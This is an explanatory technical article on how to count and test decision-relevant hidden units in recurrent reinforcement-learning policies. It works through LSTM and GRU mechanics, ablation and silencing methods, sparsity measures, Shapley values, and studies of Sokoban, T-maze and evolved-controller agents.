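# Sparsity and Modularity of Decision-Relevant Hidden Units in Recurrent Reinforcement-Learning Policies

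## What a recurrent policy is and when a hidden unit matters to its actions

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into an action, and in most current work that rule is a neural network. A recurrent policy is a network that carries a vector of numbers from one time step to the next as memory. At each step, it updates the vector with the new observation and computes its action from the result. Each component of the vector is a hidden unit, and a policy may have anywhere from a few dozen to several thousand.

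Training sets the behaviour of these units without assigning any of them a function. Anyone who wants to understand, shrink or repair a trained policy therefore has to find out how many of its units affect the agent's actions, and whether those units form modules (groups that serve separate functions). Both answers depend a good deal on definitions. The same network can have one relevant unit or three, depending on what an experimenter measures.

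### Why the agent needs memory

In a small test called the T-maze, the agent sees a signal at the start of a corridor, walks to the far end, and must turn left or right there according to the signal. The junction looks the same whichever signal appeared, so a policy that depends only on the current observation will behave the same way in both cases. If the two signals are equally common, it will be right half the time at best. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (Schlegel, Tkachuk and colleagues, 2023) includes two versions of this maze among its test tasks.

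The general setting is a partially observable Markov decision process. The environment has a true state $x_t$, the agent receives only an observation $y_t$ that depends on it, and a single observation does not determine the state. An ideal agent would keep a belief, the probability of each possible state given everything observed and done so far, and update it by Bayes' rule:

$$\alpha_t(x) \;\propto\; P(y_t \mid x)\sum_{x'} P(x \mid x', a_{t-1})\,\alpha_{t-1}(x')$$

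The belief is a sufficient statistic for optimal decisions, which means that an agent that has it can decide optimally without the history (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026, *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*). In the T-maze, if the agent knows its place in the corridor, the belief reduces to one number, the probability that the signal meant "left".

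Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, argue that the hidden state needs to hold only the part of the belief on which the best action depends. This matters for counting units because a hidden state may contain a lot of information that no action uses. In one of their experiments, a linear formula recovered most of the variation in the environment's state from a policy's 64 hidden units, but the policy computed its action from a single weighted sum of those units.

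In practice, memory helps most when observations are poor. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, added a recurrent layer to a network that played Atari games and showed it one frame at a time. It matched the standard agent on both the ordinary games and versions with a flickering screen. But given the same length of history, recurrence had no systematic advantage in learning over feeding the network a stack of recent frames. *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) compared agents with and without memory on a dosing task. All of them did well when they could observe the full state. When the experimenters hid the normal cell population and added noise, the agents without memory no longer improved consistently.

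Behaviour that appears to rely on memory may have another cause. The agents in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) judged which way a cloud of noisy dots was moving, which seems to require adding up evidence over time. Agents without the recurrent layer learned the task faster and showed similar patterns of choices and response times. Their internal activity suggested that they instead reacted to extreme moments in the input. Researchers should therefore compare a recurrent agent with a memoryless one before making any claim about what its hidden units store.

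### From hidden units to action probabilities

A common form of memory is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Each of its units has two numbers: a cell state $c$, which holds stored content, and a hidden state $h$, which the rest of the network receives. At each step the network combines the encoded observation $x_t$ (some designs add the previous action) with the previous hidden state:

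$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + R_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + R_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + R_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + R_g h_{t-1} + b_g) && \text{new content}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t && \text{cell state}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
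\end{aligned}
$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ maps it to the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors unit by unit. The forget gate sets what fraction of the old content the unit keeps, the input gate sets how much new content it adds, and the output gate sets how much of the total it outputs. *LSTM* (Greff, Srivastava and colleagues, 2015) gives these equations and a version with "peepholes", which are direct connections from the cell state to the gates.

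The policy head converts the hidden state into actions. In the simplest case it is one layer of weights $V$ with biases $b$. It gives each action $a$ a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$z_t = V h_t + b, \qquad \pi(a) = \frac{e^{z_{t,a}}}{\sum_{a'} e^{z_{t,a'}}}$$

With two actions, the action probabilities depend only on the logit difference $d = z_{t,1} - z_{t,2}$, and the policy takes the first action with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$. Unit $j$ contributes $(V_{1j}-V_{2j})\,h_{t,j}$ to $d$, so $d$ is exactly the sum of the units' contributions plus a constant. This is no longer true if the head contains a nonlinear layer, as many do.

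Because of the output gate, counting active units from a snapshot of the hidden state can miss a unit that is storing information. Suppose a unit has a cell state of 1.5. When its output gate is at 0.05, its hidden state is about 0.05, so the rest of the network receives almost no signal from it. If the forget gate stays near 1 and the output gate rises to 0.95 twenty steps later, the same content appears as a hidden state of 0.86.

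The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has no such hiding place. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, list the differences: the GRU has no separate cell state, exposes its whole state at every step, and ties forgetting to writing through a single update gate $z_t$, so that

$$h_t = (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t\odot \tilde h_t$$

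where $\tilde h_t$ is the new content. A second gate, the reset gate, controls how much of the old state enters that new content. Setting a GRU unit to zero thus erases its memory and its output together, whereas in an LSTM an experimenter has to say which of the two numbers to change. The choice of design can also affect what a policy learns. On a T-maze variant that requires the agent to overwrite old signals with new ones, *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that both gated designs did far better than a plain recurrent layer, and that the LSTM generalised across corridor lengths better than the GRU.

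The convolutional LSTM arranges its units on a grid. *Convolutional LSTM Network* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for forecasting rainfall with supervised learning. It replaces the matrix products in the LSTM equations with convolutions, so the same small set of weights updates every location from its immediate neighbours. The state becomes a stack of maps, called channels, with one unit per grid square in each map. An ordinary LSTM is the special case of a grid with one square.

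The most closely studied policy of this kind plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a network with three convolutional LSTM layers of 32 channels each on a 10 × 10 grid. That makes 96 channels, or 9,600 hidden units, and the network updates them three times before each move. When the researchers replaced the cell states with their averages at the first update of every move, the share of puzzles solved fell by 21%. When they did the same to the hidden states, the network solved no puzzles, so most of its memory passes through $h$.

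Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the forget gates' values in a trained Sokoban agent with their averages, and its performance fell by less than 3%. Greff and colleagues had ranked the forget gate among the LSTM's most critical parts, based on supervised speech, handwriting and music tasks, but they trained networks without the gate from the start instead of altering a finished network. Both results can therefore be right, but a component's general importance to an architecture is a poor guide to whether a particular trained policy uses it.

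### Two routes from a unit to an action

A hidden unit can affect behaviour along two paths. On the readout path, it influences the current action through the policy head. On the recurrent path, it changes the hidden state at later steps, which influences later actions. In the T-maze, a unit that holds the signal may have zero weight in the policy head and still determine the turn at the end of the corridor by influencing another unit. Silencing blocks a unit's input to the policy head but leaves its recurrent connections intact, so it measures only the readout path. A lesion removes the unit at every step and lets the effects carry forward through the hidden state, so it measures both paths.

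The Sokoban agent shows both routes. Only the last layer's hidden state enters the head, so two thirds of the units affect actions solely through other units. Four channels, one for each direction of movement, spread the next move across the whole grid, and the head reads it from there. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the agent's action in 99.7% of cases by overwriting these channels. Another 59 channels hold the planned paths of the boxes and the player, in some cases more than ten moves ahead. When two boxes are due to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second box's move until the first box has gone through, and the move then passes to a short-term channel. A test of the readout path alone would miss the long-term channel's role.

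The effect of disturbing a hidden unit also depends on how long the disturbance lasts. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, trained agents on mazes and video games. When each agent repeated one task many times without clearing its memory, its hidden state settled into a closed loop. Trained agents returned to the loop after a small disturbance to the hidden state or the environment, while in untrained networks the disturbed and undisturbed runs drifted apart. A change to a unit at one step can therefore fade before it affects any decision, while holding the same unit at zero throughout an episode may do much more harm.

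Many policies have a second output, the value head, which estimates future reward. The estimate is used in training, but the agent can act without it. In the Sokoban network, one intermediate layer of 256 units feeds both heads. Taufeeque and colleagues think the value estimate probably comes from counting the active squares in the path channels, whereas the policy head depends only on which direction is active at the player's position. A unit could therefore strongly affect the value estimate without affecting the actions, so a score computed from the network's combined output, or from its training loss, would overstate the number of decision-relevant units. Leeftink and colleagues avoided this overlap by computing the value estimate in a separate recurrent network, whose units cannot affect actions after training.

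### Three definitions of relevance

A hidden unit is decision-relevant if changing it alters the agent's behaviour by more than a stated threshold. "Behaviour" can mean the action probabilities, the chosen action or the return, which is the total reward over an episode. A small example shows how a unit can be relevant under one of these definitions but not another. Suppose a policy has two actions and three hidden units with values (0.9, 0.5, −0.2), whose weights on the logit difference are (2, −0.1, 1), with no constant term. The units contribute 1.8, −0.05 and −0.2, which add up to 1.55 and give the first action a probability of 0.82. In this example, removing a unit means setting it to zero.

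| Unit removed | Logit difference | Probability of first action | More probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.55 | 0.82 | first |
| unit 1 | −0.25 | 0.44 | second |
| unit 2 | 1.60 | 0.83 | first |
| unit 3 | 1.75 | 0.85 | first |

If relevance is measured by the chosen action, one unit is relevant. If it is measured by the action probabilities, the number of relevant units depends on the threshold. Unit 3 changes the probability by 0.027 and unit 2 by 0.007, so one unit is relevant at a threshold of 0.1, two at 0.02, and all three at 0.005. If it is measured by the return, there may be no relevant units, since both actions could lead to the same reward from this state.

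Measuring the return can also reveal a unit that a threshold on changes in action probabilities would miss. For example, an agent might have to cross a bridge in 100 steps, where one wrong step ends the episode. If removing a unit lowers the probability of the safe action from 0.99 to 0.98 at each step, the safe action is still the most probable one. An agent that samples its actions from the policy's probabilities would cross 37% of the time with the unit and 13% without it. An agent that always takes the most probable action would cross every time, with or without the unit.

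An experimenter can measure changes in probability or choice by feeding the intact and altered networks the same recorded situations, but measuring the return requires letting the altered agent act. That agent may soon reach situations the intact agent never met, and the measured effect then includes everything that follows from its first mistake. None of the three definitions is the correct one, but a count of relevant units means little without the definition, threshold and set of situations used. The situations matter because a unit can be relevant in some and not in others. Taufeeque and colleagues could redirect the Sokoban agent through its agent-movement channels in only 53% of cases, and they attribute the low figure to moments when the agent is pushing a box and those channels have no influence.

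### Measuring sparsity

Give each unit a score $s_j \ge 0$, for instance the absolute size of its contribution to the logit difference. The simplest measure of sparsity is the number of scores above a threshold. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, regard the dependence on that threshold as a serious weakness, and the example above bears them out. A second measure is the share of the total that the top $k$ units hold: 88% for the top unit in the example, and 98% for the top two. The third is the effective number of units,

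$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j s_j\right)^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

which equals $n$ when $n$ units share the total equally and the rest have nothing. For the three contributions it is $2.05^2/3.28$, or about 1.3.

The effective number needs no threshold, and multiplying all scores by a constant does not change it. It is the inverse square of a ratio that was one of fifteen measures Hurley and Rickard tested against six requirements. Only the Gini index, often used to measure income inequality, met all six. The effective number fails two, because copying every unit doubles it and adding units with a score of zero leaves it unchanged, even though the network is then sparser. Both properties are reasonable for a count of relevant units but not for comparing networks of different sizes. Dividing the effective number by the total number of units removes both problems.

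A low effective number means that the scores are unequal, but a few units may still not be enough to run the policy. Suppose one unit has a score of 10 and a hundred others have 0.1 each. The effective number is about 4, yet the top four units hold only about half of the total, and a policy that kept just those four could behave quite differently. Finding out whether a few units suffice takes a separate experiment.

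Averaging can mislead too. If a different unit determines the action in each of ten situations, the effective number of units is 1 in each situation but 10 when calculated from scores averaged over all ten. A study should therefore report whether it measured sparsity within individual situations or across them.

### Sparse activity, sparse weights and sparse relevance

Researchers use "sparse" to describe activity (few units are far from zero), weights (few connections are far from zero) and relevance (few units affect the actions). The three-unit policy has an effective number of 2.3 for its activations, 1.9 for its readout weights and 1.3 for its contributions. Unit 2 accounts for much of the gap because it is fairly active but has almost no weight.

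Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, construct an extreme case, a GRU with two units and fixed weights:

$$v_t = \tfrac12 v_{t-1} + \tfrac12\tanh(y_t), \qquad w_t = \tfrac12 w_{t-1} + \tfrac12\tanh(2w_{t-1})$$

The unit $v$ keeps a fading record of the observations $y_t$. The unit $w$ receives no input, and from any positive starting value it climbs to about 0.96 and stays there. Much of the time, $w$ is the most active unit in the network, but if the output depends on $v$ alone, $w$ cannot affect any action through either the readout or the recurrent connections.

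Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that large policies can contain a lot of such activity. They left the recurrent weights at their random starting values and trained only the remaining layers, which in one GRU agent meant training 331,778 of about 1.12 million parameters. Across a wide range of memory and control tasks, these agents performed about as well as fully trained ones, with modest losses on a few. The result has limits, since earlier work that they cite found failures on counting tasks. Where it holds, the random layer supplies many signals that training never shaped, and the later layers determine which of them affect the agent's actions.

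Sparse weights are easy to measure but, on their own, are weak evidence of which hidden units are relevant. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) applies a rule from neuroscience, that a neuron either excites or inhibits all of its targets, and reports compact connectivity in the recurrent action and value networks of agents for a simulated lunar lander and a simulated running robot. Such connectivity doesn't imply that few units are relevant. Suppose 100 units form a chain, each passing a signal to the next, with only the last connected to the policy head. Each unit has a single outgoing connection, and a brief signal activates one unit at a time, so weights and activity are both about as sparse as they can be. Yet lesioning any unit stops the signal, so all 100 are relevant.

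Sparse relevance also does not imply modularity. If 5 of a policy's 128 hidden units carry all its decisions and each contributes to both steering and braking, the policy is sparse, but its steering cannot be removed without damaging its braking. A policy can also be modular without being sparse, for example if it uses 64 units for steering and the other 64 for braking. Counting the relevant units therefore cannot show whether a policy is modular. Testing for modules requires damaging one group of units and checking whether another group still performs its function.

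A policy's division into modules also doesn't establish which hidden units matter to its actions. *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies with a central controller, two intermediate "latent" modules and two action modules, trained to balance a pole on a cart. When the direct connections from the controller to the action modules were cut in 240 trained models, leaving only the route through the latent modules, average returns fell to between 10 and 32, compared with 22.8 for random play. The latent modules did affect behaviour by setting how much of the controller's signal reached the actions, but the route through them could not sustain the policy's performance alone.

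## Ablation: what happens when hidden units are removed

The most direct way to test whether a hidden unit matters is to remove it and see what the agent does. A hidden unit is a number that the network recomputes at every step, so an experimenter removes it by overwriting that number. The result depends on the replacement value. It also depends on how many units are removed at once, because a policy may hold the same information in several places.

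### Carrying out an ablation

The experimenter first picks a unit or a set of units, such as those whose activity rises steadily during a delay. The experimenter then chooses a replacement value for their activity and decides whether to apply it once or at every step. In an LSTM, the experimenter must also decide whether to alter the hidden state, the cell state or both. The altered agent then plays several episodes, and the experimenter compares its return with the intact agent's. The same steps work for a direction in the hidden state, meaning a weighted combination of units.

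The last step is to repeat the procedure with random sets of units of the same size. If removing 20 rising units halves an agent's score, that is little evidence that those units are especially important unless removing 20 random units does less harm.

The simplest ablation replaces a unit's value with zero, which assumes that zero means no signal. This assumption can fail, as in a small T-maze policy where unit $u$ is always 0.9 and unit $v$ is 0.9 after a "left" signal and −0.9 after a "right" signal. At the junction, the logit difference between turning left and turning right is $d = 2u + 2v - 1.8$. This is 1.8 after "left" and −1.8 after "right", so the agent turns the correct way 86% of the time.

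| Unit replaced | Replacement value | Correct after "left" | Correct after "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 86% | 86% |
| $u$ | zero | 50% | 97% |
| $u$ | mean, or value from another episode | 86% | 86% |
| $v$ | zero or mean | 50% | 50% |
| $v$ | value from another episode | 86% or 14% | 86% or 14% |

Unit $u$ carries no information about the signal, but setting it to zero still harms the policy because its constant value acts as part of the policy head's bias. Replacing the unit's value with its mean preserves that constant and shows that the unit contributed nothing else. Setting units to zero may be a useful test for someone who wants to delete them to make the network smaller, but someone studying what the agent remembers should use the mean or a value from another episode.

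Replacing a unit's value with its mean can give the unit a value that it never takes in the intact agent. This happens with $v$, whose mean is zero. In this policy the result is an even choice between left and right, but a nonlinear layer or another hidden unit could respond unpredictably to an input that training never produced. A value from another episode is always one that the unit does take, but it may contradict the rest of the hidden state. In half of the cases the other episode had the same signal and nothing changes, and in the other half $v$ encodes one direction while any other unit that stores the signal encodes the opposite one. The value should also come from the same time step, because otherwise a replaced unit that tracks time will encode the wrong time.

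*Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents* (Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin, 2006) used a related method on small recurrent controllers whose neurons either fire or stay silent. The chosen neuron fires at random, at its average rate in the intact agent, which keeps it within its normal range and destroys only the timing of its activity.

Replacing a hidden unit's activation with an unusual value does more damage in a recurrent policy than in a feedforward network, because it distorts the next hidden state as well as the current output. If the experimenter repeats the replacement at every step, then after a few dozen steps the whole hidden state may be far from any that occurred in training. A fall in return could then mean either that the agent has lost something the unit provided or that the remaining units are receiving inputs they can't handle. Ablating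 the unit for only a few steps makes the second explanation less likely, but no replacement value rules it out.

Ablating random sets of units is a partial control, because the sets match the chosen units only in number. If the chosen units are more active than average, setting them to zero changes the network more than setting random units to zero, whatever the units do. Repeating the ablation on an agent whose task doesn't need the units' supposed function is a useful extra check.

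### Time cells, ramping cells and random cells

Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, ran most of these checks on LSTM policies. They trained 50 agents on each of two tasks. In the timing task, the agent saw two stimuli, 20 steps apart and each lasting 10 to 40 steps, and had to indicate which was longer. In the working-memory task, it saw one of two stimuli, waited 40 steps without input, and then had to choose the one it had not seen. Each agent had 128 LSTM units, followed by a layer of 128 linear units that fed both the policy and the value estimate. The agents chose correctly on more than 90% of trials before their weights were frozen.

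The study grew out of neuroscience research on two types of cell in animals' brains: "time cells", which fire at a particular moment of a delay, and "ramping cells", whose activity steadily rises or falls. Many neuroscientists suspect that animals use these cells to keep time and to remember. The trained agents had units of both types. Lin and colleagues counted a unit as a ramping cell if its average activity followed a straight line with a correlation of at least 0.9, and as a time cell if its activity carried more information about elapsed time than 99% of shuffled versions of that activity. Some units could count as both. If the agents depended on these cells, removing them should impair performance more than removing units at random.

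The researchers removed 5 units, then 10, and so on up to 125, drawing them from the time cells, the ramping cells or the whole population. For each agent, they repeated the selection 50 times for each group and number of units, so that a few very important units would not determine the results, and tested performance over 100 trials. This produced 3,750 altered versions of each agent for each kind of ablation.

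The experiments used two kinds of ablation, lesions and silencing. A lesion sets the hidden state and cell state of the chosen units to zero at every step. Silencing lets the LSTM layer run normally but sets the chosen units to zero in a copy of its output, and the later layers receive that copy.

In both tasks, lesioning time cells, ramping cells or random cells reduced performance equally. Performance fell as more units were lesioned, then levelled off near chance. Silencing also had about the same effect for every cell type, but Lin and colleagues had to silence many more units than they had to lesion before performance dropped. They conclude that the policy relies on "a highly distributed code", and that time and ramping cells contribute in large part by sustaining the network's recurrent activity.

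The overlap between groups makes the equal damage less surprising. Time cells were common, and in untrained networks almost every unit met the criterion. When a group had too few cells to fill a set, the researchers added other cells, and any two sets of 125 units out of 128 share at least 122. Only the smaller sets can reveal a difference between types, and even a small random set would often consist largely of time cells. The result is good evidence that these cells have no special role, but it cannot show that their importance is exactly average.

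Other findings from the same agents support that reading. A linear decoder recovered elapsed time from the hidden units just as accurately on incorrect trials as on correct ones. When Lin and colleagues gave the policy and the value estimate separate recurrent networks, the value network developed ramping cells and the policy network developed almost none. Many of these agents failed to learn, so this result comes only from those that did. An agent can act without its value estimate, so many of the ramps in the shared network may have been there to support training.

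### What the gap between lesions and silencing means

Silencing affects only the readout path, whereas a lesion also affects the recurrent path. A rough calculation shows why their effects can differ so much. Suppose that at the end of the memory task the logit difference is 4, with all 128 units contributing equally. The agent is then right 98% of the time. Silencing half of the units cuts the difference to 2, and the agent is still right 88% of the time. Suppose instead that lesioning a handful of units makes the network lose 5% of the remembered signal at each step. After 40 steps only 13% of the signal remains, the logit difference is about 0.5, and accuracy is 63%. The readout can tolerate large losses because it adds up many contributions once, whereas small losses in the recurrent path compound at every step.

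Part of the gap might come from lesions pushing the network into unfamiliar states rather than from lost memory. Lin and colleagues lesioned control agents trained on a version of the memory task in which the left option was always correct, and their performance stayed largely intact. If unfamiliar states alone caused the harm, these agents should have performed worse too. The control is only partial, though, because the biases of the later layers could still produce a fixed answer whatever happened to the hidden units.

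A cleaner test than silencing a unit would be to block its signals to the other hidden units while leaving its influence on the current action. In 2000, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin did this in *Who Does What?* to the motor neurons of small recurrent controllers evolved for simulated foraging agents. The motor neurons' signals to the rest of the network contributed almost nothing in an agent with a position sensor, but a lot in two agents whose memory depended on feedback from those neurons. Units that play the same role in producing the current action can therefore differ greatly in how much they contribute through their recurrent connections.

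The curves alone do not settle whether the code is "highly distributed", because random removal cannot easily separate many small contributions from a few interchangeable ones. If only ten of the 128 units carried the answer to the policy head, but any one of them was enough, silencing 100 units at random would remove all ten only about 8% of the time. The agent would seem almost unaffected even though 118 units were irrelevant to its readout. A readout spread evenly over all 128 units would also be robust. Telling the two apart requires the reverse experiment, in which the policy head receives input from only a few chosen units.

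A steep fall in performance under lesions is also ambiguous, because either a small core of essential units or an evenly spread but fragile memory could produce it. If the memory depends on a core of ten units and fails when any of them is missing, removing five units at random hits the core in about a third of draws, and average performance falls quickly. The variation between draws would distinguish the two cases, because with a small core some draws do no harm and others destroy the memory. So the findings rule out a readout that depends on a few irreplaceable units, but they don't show how many units are decision-relevant.

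### Clearing the memory of a Sokoban agent

Taufeeque and colleagues first sorted all 96 channels of the Sokoban network by what they seemed to represent. Twenty tracked the future paths of boxes, 10 tracked the future path of the player, and 29 combined several directions. These 59 are the "path channels". Of the remaining 37, 8 represented the next move, 8 mostly marked targets, boxes or the player, and 21 had no pattern that the researchers could describe.

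The researchers then tested this sorting with an ablation designed to stay close to the network's normal states. They set the chosen channels' stored values to zero and let the network recompute those channels from the observation and the remaining channels. An ablated channel loses what it stored but can still contribute within a single step. They measured the drop in the share of medium-difficulty puzzles that the agent solved.

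| Channels cleared | Number | Fall in solve rate | Fall per channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| path channels | 59 | 57.6% (± 2.8) | 0.98 |
| random subset of path channels | 37 | 41.3% (± 2.4) | 1.12 |
| all other channels | 37 | 10.5% (± 1.9) | 0.28 |

The middle row controls for the larger number of path channels. Clearing path channels did about four times as much damage as clearing an equal number of other channels. The damage was also roughly proportional to the number of path channels cleared. If all 59 counted equally, clearing 37 would cause a loss of about 36%. These results don't suggest that a few path channels hold most of the plan, although clearing channels one by one or in small groups would test this better.

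The ablation measures only what a channel carries from one step to the next, and a channel that carries almost nothing can still be decisive for the current action. The other 37 channels include the eight next-move channels, through which the plan reaches the policy head. Clearing the memory of these eight does little because the network works out the next move afresh each time.

On 10,000 recorded moves, Taufeeque and colleagues overwrote groups of channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked almost every time with the channels that feed the head, 98.9% of the time with the four channels that mark the next move at the player's own square, and 86.3% of the time with the box-path channels. Adding the player's path channels to the box-path channels raised the last figure only to 88.1%. Probes, which are linear formulas trained to predict the plan from the hidden state, were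 less effective when used for the same purpose, succeeding 82.5% of the time for box movements and 20.7% for the player's. According to the researchers, the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

Ablation tests whether an agent performs worse without a group of units, at least under the particular replacement used. A successful overwrite shows only that the units can change the action. Overwriting the box-path channels redirects the agent, and clearing all the path channels makes it fail most of the puzzles it otherwise solves. Together, these results are stronger evidence that the path channels matter than either would be alone.

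Each channel has one unit for each square of the board, so the 59 channels contain 5,900 of the network's 9,600 hidden units, or 61%. The outer squares are always walls, which leaves 64 squares in play and 3,776 units in these channels. A single move may depend on far fewer units. The four channels that mark the next move mark it at the player's square, so four of their 400 units may be enough to determine the action. Because all squares share the same weights, it makes sense to count channels when asking what the network has learned, but individual squares are better for explaining a particular move.

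The network also has several channels for the same direction, for example six that track boxes due to move down. Taufeeque and colleagues see two uses for this duplication. Each convolution reaches only neighbouring squares, so having copies in several layers lets a plan spread several squares within one step. The copies also allow separate short-term and long-term plans. Deleting one of the six might therefore slow planning or make the network fail only certain puzzles, and it might have no visible effect on an easy board.

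To check whether the findings applied to more than one network, the researchers trained four more from different random starting points and labelled their channels automatically. A channel received a label if it predicted a certain movement with a score above 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The networks had 28 to 36 channels for box and player paths and six to eight for the next move, and they had the same types of connection for extending plans and choosing between them. The labels and connections therefore replicate, but the ablation figures still come from one network. Lin and colleagues used 50 agents per task but did not work out what each unit did.

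### Redundancy and Shapley values

Suppose two units both store the T-maze signal, and the agent turns correctly as long as it has either one. An experimenter who removes units one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although the agent fails when both are removed.

The Shapley value, a tool from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly, deals with this by testing each unit with every possible subset of the others. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan et al., 2005) describes the procedure, which starts with all units removed and restores them one by one in some order. The Shapley value of unit $i$ is the rise in performance when that unit is restored, averaged over all possible orders. With the two T-maze units, whichever is restored first brings back full performance, and the other adds nothing. Each is first in half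 of the orders, so each has a value of one half.

*Neuron Shapley* (2020) gives an equivalent formula in terms of sets. If $v(S)$ is the performance when only the units in $S$ are intact, and there are $N$ units, then

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \frac{v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the sets of the same size as $S$, so every size has equal weight in the average. A unit that never changes performance, whichever other units are present, has a value of zero. Units that contribute identically have equal values, and all the values add up to the difference between the intact network's performance and its performance with every unit removed. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the full set of these axioms, as *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) notes in applying it to networks that learn a series of tasks.

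Shapley values don't distinguish two interchangeable units from two that are both indispensable. If the agent needed both T-maze units, each would still have a value of one half, because only the unit restored last would raise performance.

| | Either unit is enough | Both units are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing one unit | 0 | 1 |
| Loss from removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | ½ | ½ |
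| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

The last row shows a measure that Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) use in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* to tell such cases apart. It is the value of the pair as a single unit, minus the sum of each member's value when the other is missing. A negative result means overlap, and a positive one means the units achieve more together than separately.

### Evolved controllers

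Researchers worked on this problem in recurrent controllers well before deep reinforcement learning. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues built a ten-neuron network by hand with redundant neurons, feedback, and neurons that changed how others responded. Removing one neuron at a time missed three neurons that could substitute for one another. Scoring neurons by their activity was no better, since it gave a high score to a neuron with no effect on performance. The researchers instead removed neurons in many combinations, then jointly fitted a contribution for each neuron and a curve that predicted performance from the total contribution of the intact neurons. When they fitted these to 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations, the predictions for 230 test combinations had a correlation of 0.998 with the actual results.

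They applied the same method to the evolved foraging agents and measured how concentrated the contributions were in each network, from 0 (all neurons contribute equally) to 1 (one neuron contributes everything). Three agents scored 0.56, 0.35 and 0.47. When no contribution is negative, the effective number of units is $N/(1+(N-1)L^2)$, where $L$ is the score and $N$ is the number of neurons. The first two agents had ten neurons each, so they had about 2.6 and 4.8 effective units. In all three agents, one "command neuron" that switched the agent between modes of behaviour contributed heavily.

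*Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which replaced these fitted contributions with Shapley values, a division that follows from axioms. Saggie-Wexler and colleagues then used the method on ten-neuron recurrent controllers for agents that had to stand still on food for an exact number of steps before eating it. With only ten neurons, they could test every combination. As the required wait rose from one step to six, the contributions became more evenly spread across the network. The agents had the same sensors and motors throughout, so the longer count must have involved more neurons. This suggests that a count of relevant units is specific to a policy and its task, and that a harder memory task can change the count for the same architecture.

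Saggie-Wexler and colleagues also compared controllers whose neurons responded only to their present inputs with controllers whose neurons kept a voltage from step to step. Control depended on fewer neurons in the second type. An LSTM unit also stores content by itself, so LSTM policies could plausibly need fewer units than plain recurrent ones for a given memory, but this evidence comes from very small networks trained in a different way.

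Fakhar and Hilgetag analysed a neural network that played Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had produced both its wiring and its weights, and it scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random play. Output neuron 0 seemed unimportant when they removed neurons one at a time. But when they removed connections one at a time, removing the connection from neuron 0 to itself did the most harm, more than removing the neuron with all 11 of its connections.

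The neuron represented "no action". One of its inputs kept exciting it, while its connection to itself inhibited it. Cutting the self-connection made the neuron overactive, and the agent froze. Cutting the input as well restored the agent's play. Deleting the whole neuron also avoided the problem, because no neuron was left to become overactive. A lesion can therefore do harm by releasing activity that the removed part was suppressing, and a second lesion can undo the harm.

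Shapley analysis ranked neuron 0 first. Fakhar and Hilgetag treat this as correcting the single-lesion results, which they call biased. That seems right if the aim is to find the parts involved in the mechanism, since the ranking led them to the self-connection and the input that competed with it. But the otherwise intact agent plays about as well without neuron 0, so the single lesion correctly measured the effect of removing that neuron alone. The neuron's high Shapley value reflects what happens when other neurons are missing too.

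### The cost of testing combinations

An exact Shapley value requires the performance of every combination of intact and removed units. Ten neurons have 1,024 combinations. The 128 units in Lin and colleagues' agents would have about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, too many to test, so researchers estimate the values in one of two ways. One is to sample, as Fakhar and Hilgetag did with 1,000 random orders. Using that many orders for a policy with 128 units would require evaluating about 128,000 altered agents, or 12.8 million trials at 100 trials each. That may be feasible for a short memory task but would take a lot of computation for a game with long episodes. The other way is to test some combinations and predict the rest. Kaufman and colleagues did this for eight pairs of sensory neurons in a worm, using 31 laser-ablation experiments instead of all 256, and their predictor explained between 65%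 and 80% of the variation.

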